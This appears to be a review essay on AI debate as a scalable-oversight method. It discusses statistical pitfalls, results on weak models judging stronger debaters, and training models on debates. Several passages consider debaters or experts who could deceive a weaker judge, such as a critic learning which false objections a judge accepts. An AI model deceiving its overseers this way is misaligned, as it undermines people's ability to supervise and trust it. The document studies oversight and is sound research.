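In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran more than 40 experiments with language models as judges and collected over 75,000 decisions. All of the experiments drew on 100 pairs of true and false statements, which the researchers turned into 200 debates. More decisions about the same statements make the results more precise for those statements, but provide little evidence of how judges would do on others.

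The 100 pairs are also related. They cover ten topics, and Carro and colleagues wrote each topic's false statements to fit one false belief, such as that supersonic airliners never existed. A judge who holds that belief is likely to get several of them wrong. To estimate accuracy on new topics, an analysis would have to treat each topic as a cluster, which leaves only ten clusters. In the experiments with people, each participant judged a single debate, so one person's habits could not affect several results.

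In peer debate, the agents' answers are also clustered. Ferreira and colleagues report that agents changed from wrong to right in 7.6% of cases and from right to wrong in 4.0%, counting each agent on each question as one case. With three agents and 100 questions, the standard error of the 3.6-point difference would be 2.0 points if the agents changed independently and 3.4 if they always changed together. The published figures are more precise because they combine many such debates, but any study that counts every agent or turn as a new observation can understate its standard error in this way.

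Ferreira and colleagues calculated confidence intervals for teams of different models by resampling the teams. These intervals account for variation between teams but not between questions, because all the teams answered the same 100 questions on each task. A second set of questions gave a similar result, so the vote's lead over debate is unlikely to have come from an unusual choice of questions.

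### What a second seed measures

Papers often report results for several seeds, which are numbers that fix a program's random choices. A seed can control which questions are chosen or how the model's answers are sampled. In the study by Ferreira and colleagues, a new seed meant new questions. Huang and Caragea did three runs on the same products, and the scores had a standard deviation of less than half a point. Drawing a new set of 1,610 products would add variation that those runs don't measure. At 86% accuracy, the standard error from both sources, repeated runs and the choice of products, is about 0.9 points.

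Agreement between seeds can also look better than it is. Across Ferreira and colleagues' two question sets, the scores of lone agents and of debates among identical agents had a correlation of 0.978. Most of this probably comes from the large gap between weak and strong models, which would appear with almost any questions. The small differences between debate and voting may be less stable, and the tasks on which they were significant changed from one set to the other.

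### How much scores change from run to run

The most detailed measurements of run-to-run variation concern methods other than debate. *ReasonBENCH* (Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues, 2025) tested ten ways of using GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, running each 30 times on each of six tasks. The methods included a single answer, a vote and several searches through possible steps. The study also tested 12 models with the same simple prompt.

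On HotpotQA, where each question requires facts from several documents, the best method beat the second-best in 77% of paired runs. Researchers who ran each method once could therefore have missed the better one nearly a quarter of the time. In a similar comparison of models, the best beat the second-best in 88% of paired runs.

Scores varied about as much at a temperature of zero as at 0.7, and in some cases more. Potatmitis and colleagues suggest that the variation may come from how a provider groups requests from different users, from other differences in its hardware and software, or from random choices within the methods themselves. Giving models more time to reason raised the cost without making their scores reliably higher or steadier.

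They also found that differences between tasks, questions and methods, together with token use, explained about three quarters of the variation in individual results. Differences between runs that affected a whole task explained only about 1%. Most of the remaining quarter was probably luck on individual questions, though the analysis cannot separate luck from unmeasured causes. If it was luck, a benchmark with more questions would reduce this noise, as the formula for the standard error predicts.

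Voting had the noisiest scores of the ten methods relative to its average score, which was 0.23, compared with 0.28 for a single answer with written reasoning. This is surprising because voting usually helps on mathematics and multiple-choice questions. However, the tasks here included writing sonnets and computer code, where there may have been few matching replies for a majority vote to count.

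Conversations with several turns can be much less consistent than single answers. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split 600 complete instructions, such as maths problems and programming tasks, into pieces. A simulated user revealed at most one piece per turn. They tested 15 models ten times on each split instruction and compared the results with those for the complete instruction.

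Models scored 39% lower on average when they received the instruction in pieces. To see why, Laban and colleagues compared the 90th percentile of scores on each instruction, which represents the best runs, with the 10th percentile. The 90th percentile fell by only 16% on average, but the gap between the two more than doubled, to about 50 points. On tasks with only right and wrong answers, the gap for one instruction is usually 0 or 100 points, so a large average gap means that a model often solved a task in some runs and failed the same task in others.

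Laban and colleagues tested models that received a question in pieces and had to work with missing information, whereas debaters normally have the whole question from the beginning. When the researchers put all the pieces into one message, performance recovered to 95% of its original level. Some of the causes they identified could also affect debates, especially the models' tendency to rely on their own earlier wrong answers. But the experiment cannot show how often this happens in a debate, and its 50-point gap is not an estimate of the noise in debate scores.

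When GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini had complete instructions, lowering the temperature reduced the gap between good and bad runs by 50% to 80%. In the longer conversations, a gap of around 30 points remained even when both the model and the simulated user were set to a temperature of zero. A small difference in one reply can change every later turn. Each round of a debate also builds on the last, so researchers who want to know how consistent a debate is have to repeat all of it. Rerunning only the final vote or the judge's decision would miss the variation in the earlier rounds.

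### Errors that more data will not remove

More questions and repeated runs reduce random noise, but they do not correct a fault that affects one method every time. When Potatmitis and colleagues improved their prompts and the program that read the answers, average scores rose for every method, but the confidence intervals stayed about as wide. The original scores had been too low even where their intervals were narrow.

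Ministral's poor voting result on GSM8K may be an error of this kind. Compared with a single greedy answer, the vote lost 27 right answers and gained three, far too large a difference to be chance. But Hu and colleagues found that some of the lost answers were empty and others were strange, such as votes for 3 where the right answer was 32. The sampling temperature could have contributed, and so could the length limit, because each voting answer could use only a third as many tokens as the greedy one. A reply cut off after the first digit of 32 would count as a vote for 3.

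The context-window problem described earlier affected only five of the models that Ferreira and colleagues tested, but it was severe. When seven copies of Qwen3.5-27B debated, 93% to 100% of their final replies on GSM8K, MMLU and the biographies were empty. Leaving out the affected comparisons cut debate's apparent deficit from 1.84 points to 0.30, and rerunning them with larger windows removed most of the rest.

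Some problems of this kind may remain in Ferreira and colleagues' MMLU-Pro scores. Qwen3.5-27B scored 78% alone, 70% by vote and 53% in debate, although debate had helped it on the easier MMLU. Without this model, the vote's average lead over debate falls from 2.0 points to 1.3. With Qwen3.5-9B, such problems may have lowered the vote's score instead, which would explain much of debate's 15-point lead over the vote. The vote scored 61%, compared with 72% for a lone agent. A vote among nine answers should rarely score so far below a single answer. However, the lone agent could check its answer again, which might have corrected a reply that was cut short.

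The software recognised reasoning models by their names and missed eight of them, which led to the thinking limit that lowered the voting scores on GPQA Diamond. In the worst case, only 60% of the replies in the vote contained a readable answer. With the full thinking allowance, voting scores rose by as much as 34 points. Both faults would be easy to notice if papers reported the share of empty or unreadable replies for each method and round.

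A program that scores a debate can record the wrong answer, because a debater often repeats a peer's answer before giving its own. In the arithmetic example, an agent might write, "The other agent says the answer is 25, but multiplication comes first, so the answer is 13." A program that takes the first answer it finds would record 25 and mark a correct reply wrong. It could also give a mistaken agent credit for quoting a correct peer. Voting avoids this error because agents that answer independently have no peers to quote.

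Ferreira and colleagues avoided this problem by taking the last explicitly stated answer. The last number may not be the answer, because an agent may finish with "The answer is 13, not 25." They also counted a question as wrong if no agent gave a readable answer. Dropping such questions would have raised the score of whichever method failed to answer most often.

Similar mistakes can affect a judge's verdict. The models that checked the biographies labelled claims "supported", "contradicted" or "unverifiable", but sometimes wrote "unsupported". A program that searched for the word "supported" would have matched "unsupported" too and counted the claim as correct, so Ferreira and colleagues added a rule for this case.

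**Speaking order.** Carro and colleagues cite earlier evidence that judges can favour the second speaker when that debater has seen the first one's argument. Suppose a judge decides half of all debates correctly on the arguments and otherwise picks the second speaker. The judge would be 100% accurate if the truthful debater always spoke second and 50% accurate if it always spoke first. An experiment with only one order would therefore measure the effect of speaking order as well as the judge's ability.

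To avoid this, Carro and colleagues had both debaters write each turn at the same time, without seeing the other's new argument. They then presented each debate in both orders, so 100 pairs of statements produced 200 debates. In the example, averaging the two orders gives an accuracy of 75%, and comparing them shows how much the judge favours the second speaker. Because the two versions contain the same arguments, they belong in one cluster.

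Swapping the speaking order is harder when one debater proposes a solution and the other criticises it, because the solution has to come first. Researchers can instead report the judge's accuracy separately for right and wrong solutions. If the critic speaks last, a judge that favours the last speaker will reject too many right solutions and appear unusually good at catching wrong ones. A benchmark of mostly wrong solutions would then make the judge look better than it is.

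## Does a debate help a judge who cannot check the answer alone?

Debate sometimes helps such a judge. It helps most when the debaters have read something the judge has not, or when the critic is clearly better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. Otherwise, debate has often left judges no more accurate, and some language models have judged worse after reading a debate. In the most successful recent experiments, the critic was free to say what it believed, so the results are better evidence of the value of an honest second opinion than of protection against a dishonest one.

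### The judge's baselines

When ordinary models debate before a judge and are not trained on the outcome, the proposer's solution doesn't change, so only the judge can benefit. The debate should therefore be compared with giving the same judge less help, by having the judge answer alone, see only the proposer's solution, or hear the proposer defend it unopposed (consultancy).

A judge answering alone has to produce an answer, while the other judges only have to check one, which is often easier. Their accuracy also depends on how often the proposer is right. If the proposer is right on 75% of questions, a judge who approves every answer is 75% accurate without checking any of them.

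### Debaters who have read a text that the judge has not

Early experiments gave the debaters an advantage over the judge by hiding a text from the judge. The questions came from QuALITY, a multiple-choice test about long passages. In papers including *Two-turn debate doesn't help humans answer hard reading comprehension questions*, Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that short debates did not make human judges more accurate. Michael and colleagues (2023) then found that judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy when the debaters had the passage and the judges did not. Khan and colleagues (2024) showed that debates between stronger language models also helped weaker models to judge, and that judges became even more accurate when the researchers made the debaters more persuasive.

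A judge who has not read the passage can do little better than guess, so debate has a lot of room to help. The debaters could also cite verified quotes from the passage. If one debater claims that a character never came home and the other quotes the line in which she unlocks her front door, the judge learns the decisive fact and hardly needs to weigh the arguments. Debate's advantage shrank when judges could read the passage themselves, which suggests that part of the gain came from finding evidence rather than better checking.

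In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) extended the test to tasks where the judge is a weaker model than the debaters but sees everything they see. Judges did better with debate than alone on the hidden-text questions, but results on other tasks were mixed. When the debaters could choose which answer to defend, judges accepted wrong answers less often in debate than in consultancy. Stronger debaters made judges more accurate, though by less than in earlier studies.

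An AI system that people cannot supervise directly will probably have advantages over its judge beyond access to a hidden document. It may reason better than the judge about material that both can see, and the hidden-text results provide little evidence about that case.

### A critic that may agree

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports the most detailed test of that case. It uses 976 competitive programming problems from CodeContests+ and the 120 evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, which require a solver to infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid. A program can mark answers to both exactly.

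1. A strong model, the proposer, writes a solution.
2. A second copy of that model, the critic, reads the solution, reasons about it and declares that it agrees or disagrees.
3. The two exchange rebuttals, each writing without seeing the other's new speech.
4. A weaker model from the same family rules the solution correct or incorrect.

The judge ruled on the same solutions in every format, so any difference between formats comes from what else it read. Some models were much more capable than their judges. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62.5% of the ARC puzzles alone, while its judge, Gemini 3 Flash, solved only 12.5%. The gap was smaller for OpenAI's open gpt-oss models on code, where the model solved 67.7% alone and its judge 59.0%.

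The three researchers later added a set of olympiad-level maths problems and plain accuracy figures in *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026). The table shows how much more accurate the judge was after a full debate than after consultancy.

| Task | Debaters | Judge | Gain in accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +10.8 | 5.0 to 17.5 |
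| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +10.9 | 4.2 to 17.6 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +7.6 | 5.2 to 9.7 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.3 | −0.4 to 3.1 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | +0.6 | −2.2 to 3.4 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +2.5 | 1.0 to 4.1 |
| Maths | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +5.0 | 1.8 to 8.1 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | +1.5 | −0.5 to 3.4 |

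Five of the eight intervals exclude zero. The two largest gains are each a net 13 puzzles out of about 120, so their intervals are wide. For the two pairs that gained nothing on code, the experiment could reliably detect only effects of about three to five points or more on its main measure, so a small benefit remains possible.

Most of the improvement came from judges rejecting more wrong solutions. Qwen3.5-122B was right on 73.7% of the code problems. Debate raised its judge's overall accuracy by 7.6 points and its balanced accuracy, the unweighted average of the judge's accuracy on right solutions and on wrong ones, by 14.3 points. These figures imply that the judge rejected about 28 percentage points more of the wrong solutions and approved about as many of the right ones as before. This is useful if the verdicts are to serve as rewards in training, because rewarding a wrong solution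 teaches the model to produce more like it.

### What the critic adds to the solution alone

Consultancy is a weak baseline if the proposer's defence misleads the judge. The next table therefore includes judges who saw only the solution, and judges who saw the solution and the critic's opening assessment but no rebuttals. The scores are macro-F1, the main measure in both papers. For each class of solution, right or wrong,

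F1 = 2 × (members of the class that the judge labels correctly) / (members of the class + solutions that the judge puts in the class),

and macro-F1 is the average of the two F1 scores. If 60.8% of solutions are right and a judge approves them all, F1 is 0.756 for right solutions and zero for wrong ones, so macro-F1 is 0.378 even though accuracy is 60.8%.

| Task and debaters | Solution only | Consultancy | Solution and critique | Full debate |
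|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Logic, Opus 4.6 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Code, Qwen3.5-122B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Code, gpt-oss-120B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Code, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
| Maths, Qwen3.5-122B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| Maths, gpt-oss-120B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
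| Maths, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

Debate clearly helped in four of the eight cases, compared with showing the judge the solution alone. On maths, the gpt-oss judge was five points more accurate after debate than after consultancy, but its macro-F1 after debate (0.746) was no better than with the solution alone (0.750). The proposer's defence in consultancy had made the judge worse, and debate only reversed that effect. Elasky and colleagues also found, on reading the transcripts of their less capable models, that a long one-sided defence led judges to agree with wrong solutions.

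Rebuttals added nothing measurable. In the three code and logic pairs where debate helped, judges gave the same verdict with and without rebuttals on 94% to 99% of problems. On maths, the smallest judge scored 0.625 with the opening critique and 0.575 after the full debate. Longer transcripts also created a new kind of error in the larger Qwen pair. Elasky and colleagues sampled code problems where the proposer and critic both accepted the solution, and the judge accepted it before reading the rebuttals but rejected it afterwards. The judge tended to overrule them both with a counterexample it had invented, often one containing an arithmetic error. For a single verdict, then, one critique works as well as the whole debate and takes less computation. The result doesn't cover training, where rebuttals might be useful for other reasons.

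### When a critique helps

Whether debate helped depended on how much better the critic could classify solutions than the judge could with the solution alone. It was not enough for models to be better at checking solutions than at writing them. In all five code and logic pairs, the models were more accurate as checkers (76% to 91%) than as solvers (60% to 74%), yet two pairs gained nothing from debate. In those two, gpt-oss and the smaller Qwen pair on code, the critic's advantage over the judge was slightly negative and 0.7 points, respectively, so the judge had nothing to learn from the critic.

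To see whether judges checked what they read, Elasky and colleagues also recorded whether the judge had worked through the problem itself in a sample of correct verdicts. The judges in the successful pairs nearly always did, with or without a critic. The gpt-oss judge did so in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic but in only 16% to 31% with one. With a critic, it mostly summarised the two positions. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, and the pairs that passed both tests also contained the most capable models, so something else about capable models might explain the difference.

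Even the successful judges may have deferred more than they checked. Their macro-F1 was within three points of the critic's, as it would be if they had copied the critic. In the maths post, the larger Qwen judge's recall, the share of solutions in a class that it labels correctly, fell from 0.875 when the critic was right to 0.466 when the critic was wrong, which also suggests deference. Some of that drop must come from harder problems, since critics tend to err on those. Still, Elasky and colleagues concluded that the judge was probably "just rubber stamping" much of the time. The high checking rates do not contradict this, because they cover only correct verdicts, and a judge can write out a check without basing its verdict on it.

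In two further experiments on the code problems, debate's advantage over consultancy shrank when the judge or its prompt changed. A simpler prompt, without the instructions to distrust the proposer and demand proof, raised the smaller judge's consultancy score from 0.692 to 0.774 and left its debate score almost unchanged, which cut debate's advantage from 14.0 points to 7.3. Replacing the judge with Qwen3.5-122B, the same model as the debaters, cut the advantage to 3.3 points. This larger judge scored 0.801 when it saw only the solution, not far below the smaller judge's 0.833 after a full debate.

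So anyone willing to trust the large model could have it grade the solutions and skip the debate. A weaker judge is useful only if the large model might be dishonest, and no debater in these experiments had an incentive to be dishonest.

A debate uses more model calls than consultancy, so Elasky and colleagues gave the judge a second consultant, who wrote and defended a separate solution. On code, this raised macro-F1 by 2.1 points for the larger Qwen pair, which could be chance, and lowered it by 5.6 points for the smaller pair. Adding a second advocate evidently does not replace a critique. The experiment only partly controls for the number of calls, because the extra calls could also be used to take a vote over several independent verdicts by the judge on the same solution, and that comparison is missing.

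### Is the measure fair, and is it a debate?

Julian Michael, who led the 2023 study with hidden passages, raised two objections under the maths post. First, he asked for plain accuracy instead of macro-F1, because consultancy makes judges approve more solutions and macro-F1 penalises a judge that favours one verdict, even when its verdicts are no less informed. On an evenly split set of solutions, a judge that guesses at random gets a macro-F1 of 0.50 if it approves half of them and about 0.40 if it approves 90%. Michael put the second figure at 0.18, which is too low for macro-F1, but the bias he described is real.

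Elasky and colleagues replied with the accuracy figures above and a calculation of how large the bias could be. On code, the larger Qwen judge approved 79.0% of solutions after a debate and 86.4% after consultancy. Random judges with those approval rates would score 0.498 and 0.487. That is a difference of one point, while the real judge's scores differed by 14. The researchers also computed Youden's J, which is the judge's accuracy on right solutions plus its accuracy on wrong ones, minus one. It is zero for a judge that guesses at random, whatever share of solutions the judge approves. Youden's J was higher for debate in all five cases that had shown a gain.

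This settles whether the gains are real, but their size depends on the measure. On maths, the larger Qwen pair gained 15.5 points of macro-F1, 6.3 points of balanced accuracy and only 2.5 points of accuracy. A reader who saw only the macro-F1 figure would greatly overestimate how much debate helps a judge with those maths problems.

Michael's second objection was that a critic who is allowed to agree is not an opponent. He called the set-up "a scaffolded grader", meaning one model helping another to mark answers, and argued that research on supervision has to test the adversarial case. Elasky and colleagues accepted the description. They had let the critic choose whether to agree because forcing it to attack a sound solution, or forcing a consultant to defend a bad one, would have made the comparison with consultancy less fair. They plan to train models both on this game and on their version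 of a zero-sum one, in which debaters who disagree compete for the reward, debaters who agree get nothing, and both lose if they agree on something false.

I find the objection stronger than the reply.

A critic with no stake in the outcome will usually report what it finds, so the judge does well to believe it. We can infer little from this about a critic rewarded for winning, because that critic would have reason to learn which false objections this judge accepts.

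Another commenter pointed out that every judge came from the same model family as its debaters. Such a judge might follow their arguments more easily, or might share their blind spots. Elasky and colleagues thought shared blind spots were the more likely effect and promised to test judges from other families.

### Judges who start out wrong

Carro and colleagues studied debates with assigned sides, in which one debater always had to defend a false statement. Both debaters were copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and each wrote three short speeches. The judges chose between the two statements before and after reading the debate. Because the topics were obscure scientific developments, about half of the human judges began with a false general belief about their topic.

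Among the 92 people who judged a debate on their own, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Nineteen switched from the wrong statement to the right one and four switched from right to wrong, a difference that remained significant after correction for the number of tests. Accuracy rose from 61.7% to 70.2% among the 47 people with a true general belief, and from 20.0% to 44.4% among the 45 with a false one. Neither gain was significant by itself, and most people who started with a false belief still chose the wrong statement after the debate.

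Among the 80 people who questioned a single consultant, scores fell from 51.3% to 48.8% while average confidence rose by 16 points, which would be worrying in a supervisor. The contrast with debate is weaker than it looks because the debate group happened to start ten points lower. The two groups' final scores differ by nine points, with a standard error of almost eight.

Judges' confidence was a better guide to their accuracy after a debate. Carro and colleagues pooled these judges with others who had read a debate before a group discussion. Overall, 61.3% of their verdicts were right. The figure was 75.0% for verdicts given with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100, but these made up only 27.6% of the total.

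Large commercial language models, by contrast, already chose the right statement about 85% to 93% of the time without instructions about what to believe, which left little for a debate to correct. Carro and colleagues therefore told the models in the prompt to hold either the true or the false general belief, so that some judges would start out wrong. The table shows accuracy before and after the debate.

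| Judge | No assigned belief | Assigned true belief | Assigned false belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% → 78.9% | 91.4% → 93.4% | 13.1% → 8.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% → 90.4% | 86.4% → 99.5% | 16.7% → 5.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% → 96.0% | 99.0% → 100% | 6.1% → 7.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% → 91.3% | 97.0% → 100% | 3.5% → 20.2% |

With no assigned belief, only GPT-5.2 improved significantly after debate. The accuracy of the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, about what it would score by guessing. With an assigned belief, debate moved Sonnet and GPT-5.2 further towards that belief, so their accuracy rose when it was true and fell when it was false. Consultancy had the opposite effect on Sonnet, whose accuracy fell from 92% to 75% with the true belief and rose from 11% to 21% with the false one, as one would expect from a judge that defers to whoever is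 talking.

The title of the study, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, is broader than these results. Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected some of its assigned errors. The human judges actually held their beliefs, whereas a model told to answer from a false perspective may keep to it because it was prompted to stay in character as well as to change its mind for good reasons. The losses among models with no assigned belief are harder to explain this way, so they are a better reason to doubt that a weak model can replace a person as judge.

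Adding judges helped people more than models. Carro and colleagues grouped their human judges into threes after the fact and weighted each vote by confidence. The groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting people discuss the debate before they decided did not improve accuracy further. Among model judges, discussion raised the accuracy of seven-judge panels that mixed different models from 58.3% to 64.3%, but lowered the accuracy of panels of seven Sonnets from 50.9% to 48.1%. In the all-Sonnet panels, judges in the minority gave up right answers more often than wrong ones.

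### Letting the experts settle it

If a weak judge cannot settle an argument between experts, the experts could try to resolve it themselves. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared this approach with debate in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, using 620 multiple-choice questions from three very hard tests. They kept only questions on which two strong models disagreed and exactly one was right. In debate, each model defended its first answer for five turns. In disagreement resolution, the two models looked for the specific premise or step on which they differed, and either could adopt the other's answer. The judges were GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B.

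| Method | Average judge accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Two experts argue separately | 57.0% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |

Disagreement resolution beat debate in 10 of 12 combinations of experts, judge and test, and in eight of them the confidence interval for the difference excluded zero. Debate did far better than the judge alone, but that was easy here because one of the two experts was always right, so a judge who chose between them at random would score 50%. In eight of the 12 combinations, debate also did worse than showing the judge two separate arguments, so letting the experts answer each other seems to have made it harder for the judge to choose.

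Disagreement resolution, the winning method, also tests the judge very little. The experts reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and GPT-4o-mini then accepted their answer in all but two of 607 cases. Jiang and colleagues mostly measured how well two models settle a disagreement, so the method is closer to peer debate than to supervision. Always following the expert that was right more often would have scored 64.6%, slightly more than disagreement resolution, but a user would have to know in advance which expert that was.

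The experts settled their disagreements better when they could tell when to yield. Based on the published shares of each kind of move, GPT-4o abandoned 86% of its right answers and 87% of its wrong ones, so its changes of mind gave almost no indication of which answer was right. Kimi K2 abandoned 27% of its right answers and 48% of its wrong ones. Pairs that included Kimi averaged 67.6%, and pairs that included GPT-4o averaged 56.5%.

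Disagreement resolution was less useful to stronger judges. When Jiang and colleagues ranked the judges of the GPT-4o pair by how well they answered alone, disagreement resolution led debate by 6.3 points with the weakest and trailed it by about three points with the others. Judges able to follow the argument apparently learned something from the conflict that they would not have learned from a settled answer.

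Jiang and colleagues assume that the experts follow instructions and reason in good faith, and they note that a dishonest expert would threaten both methods. In a debate, an honest opponent can still object to a false claim in front of the judge. In the other method, if the dishonest expert talks the honest one into a wrong answer, the judge sees two experts agree and, on this evidence, will almost certainly accept it.

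## Does training on debates improve the answers a model gives alone?

Models usually answer more accurately on their own after training on debates, but ordinary training can produce much of the same improvement. In one experiment that roughly equalised the training effort, practice at debating made a model better in later debates but did not improve the results of voting among its independent answers. The largest published gains come from models that often failed to finish their answers before they were trained on debates.

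### Three ways to train on a debate

The methods below build on reinforcement learning, in which a model writes several answers, a program gives each a score called a reward, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. A common version, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares each answer with the others for the same question. It subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If six of eight answers receive +1 and two receive −1, each right answer gets a weight of about +0.58 and each wrong one about −1.73. If all eight receive the same reward, the model learns nothing from the question.

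Liu and colleagues call their method Self-Debate Reinforcement Learning. It works as follows on each maths problem:

1. The model writes eight solutions. A program gives +1 to the right ones and −1 to the wrong ones, and drops the problem if all eight earn the same.
2. The program picks two of the solutions, either at random or one for each of the two most common answers.
3. The model sees one solution as its own earlier answer and the other as another agent's. The prompt asks it to criticise the points of conflict, and then to defend its answer or switch.
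4. The model writes four or eight new solutions, which earn +1 or −1 in the same way. Training uses both sets.

*Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2025) proposes Multi-Agent Consensus Alignment, a training method that needs no answer key. Three copies of a model debate each other for one exchange, and the method treats the majority among their final answers as correct. If the copies finish with 13, 13 and 25 on the sum from earlier, training favours the solutions that reached 13, which is the right answer. It would favour the wrong solutions if two of the three copies had finished with 25.

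Samanta and colleagues tried four ways of training on these majorities. One of the two most successful was Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which compares a majority solution y⁺ with a minority solution y⁻ and minimises

−log σ(β[log(π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻))]).

Here π is the probability that the model being trained gives a solution, π₀ is that probability before training, β is a positive constant and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The loss falls when training raises the majority solution's probability by a larger factor than the minority solution's. The training prompts include the peers' solutions, so the model is also trained to read them.

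In *DEBATE, TRAIN, EVOLVE* (Srivastava, Bi and colleagues, 2025), agents debate until they all agree. If they still disagree after five rounds, a majority vote decides the answer. GRPO then trains a single model to reach the same answers without seeing a debate. A solution receives a reward of 2 for matching the group's answer, 0.5 for following the required format, and 0.5 × e^(−length/120) for brevity, with length in tokens. A 120-token solution in the required format therefore scores about 2.7 if it matches the group's answer and about 0.7 if it doesn't. The trained model can then rejoin the debaters for another cycle.

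### One answer before and after training

Liu and colleagues compared their method with ordinary reinforcement learning on the same maths problems, so their results show what debate practice adds to training on correct answers. The table gives average accuracy on four sets of competition problems, first after ordinary training and then after training with debate practice on the two most common answers. The longer vote used 32 answers on three of the sets and 4 answers on the fourth. The debate had five agents and one exchange, and its scores are averages over five runs.

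| Model | One answer | Vote over 4 or 32 | Vote over 5 | Debate, 10 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 30.8% → 32.3% | 36.2% → 37.4% | 32.8% → 34.1% | 33.6% → 35.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 51.1% → 52.4% | 56.2% → 60.2% | 52.8% → 54.2% | 52.9% → 57.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 52.7% → 56.3% | 58.0% → 65.0% | 54.2% → 56.7% | 53.6% → 61.6% |

Accuracy improved by 1.3 to 3.6 points on single answers and by 2.2 to 8.0 points in debates, so part of the benefit appears without any debate at test time. The smaller single-answer gains are weak evidence because two of the four sets have only 30 problems each, and one problem in either set moves the overall average by 0.8 points. When Liu and colleagues paired solutions at random instead, the 4B model's single-answer accuracy fell slightly, from 51.1% to 50.6%. The first two columns come from different testing software than the last two, so comparing a vote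 over 32 answers with a debate would be unreliable.

Samanta and colleagues found gains that look much larger, partly because they compared trained models with untrained ones. They trained four small models separately on each benchmark, using 1,500 questions for training and 500 for testing. Each debate used six answers. The next table shows accuracy before and after training with DPO, with the scores after training averaged over three seeds.

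| Model | MATH, one answer | MATH, debate | GSM8K, one answer | GSM8K, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2B | 7.7% → 23.5% | 32.4% → 42.6% | 23.0% → 43.9% | 49.6% → 58.5% |
| Llama-3B | 27.9% → 40.7% | 37.8% → 51.9% | 57.3% → 65.0% | 65.6% → 71.7% |
| Phi-4B | 34.6% → 34.6% | 44.4% → 46.7% | 67.3% → 76.9% | 79.6% → 84.7% |
| Llama-8B | 22.9% → 46.0% | 32.8% → 59.7% | 57.9% → 77.4% | 74.0% → 81.9% |

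On GSM8K, training improved single answers more than it improved debates for every model. Samanta and colleagues also plotted the results of voting among up to 20 answers and found that training improved them at every number of answers.

The models had only 256 tokens for each answer, though, and this limit probably explains a good part of the improvement. In one example, a model set up the wrong equation for two cyclists riding towards each other, started again and ran out of tokens. After training, it solved the problem in a few lines. Before training, Qwen-2B's single answers were right 7.7% of the time, so a vote over three of them could be right at most 23% of the time, yet the debate scored 32.4%. The agents may have used the second round to finish solutions they had begun in the first.

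The same caution applies to the gains on unfamiliar subjects. The abstract reports a 16.3-point improvement on GPQA's science questions. That took Qwen-2B from 0.5% to 16.8%, while guessing among the usual four options would score 25%. Most of that gain must come from the model producing readable answers more often. Samanta and colleagues report that improvements persist without the token limit, and they attribute most of them to better reasoning. But the gains in the table were measured with the limit, so they don't show how much better the models reason when they have room to finish.

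Srivastava and colleagues gave their models more room to answer. They also tested a vote over three answers from the models before training, but not after. These are their scores on the 2,400 test questions of GSM-Plus, a harder variant of GSM8K, with no spread across runs reported.

| Model | One answer | Vote over 3, before training | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 42.0% → 55.9% | 52.1% | 53.3% → 53.2% |
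| Qwen2.5-3B | 61.8% → 69.5% | 64.1% | 68.0% → 70.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.6% → 74.7% | 70.5% | 74.2% → 77.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 71.8% → 78.9% | 72.5% | 77.3% → not given |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 45.7% → 53.8% | 52.8% | 51.1% → 54.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.6% → 66.2% | 60.9% | 60.8% → 65.9% |

Here the whole benefit appears in single answers. For the five models with a debate score after training, debate beat a single answer by an average of 6.8 points before training and only 0.2 points afterwards.

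Several details suggest that these gains are too large. Srivastava and colleagues trained each model with six combinations of training length and temperature, and the main results mostly report the combination that scored best on the test. Averaged over all six, the gain on GSM-Plus is 4.9 points instead of the published 8.9. For the 14B model, no combination in the full list scores above 75.9%, three points below its score in the main results. The training set has 10,552 questions, exactly eight for each of GSM8K's 1,319 test questions. The full GSM-Plus was built the same way, so the training questions may include the 2,400 test questions, though without their correct answers.

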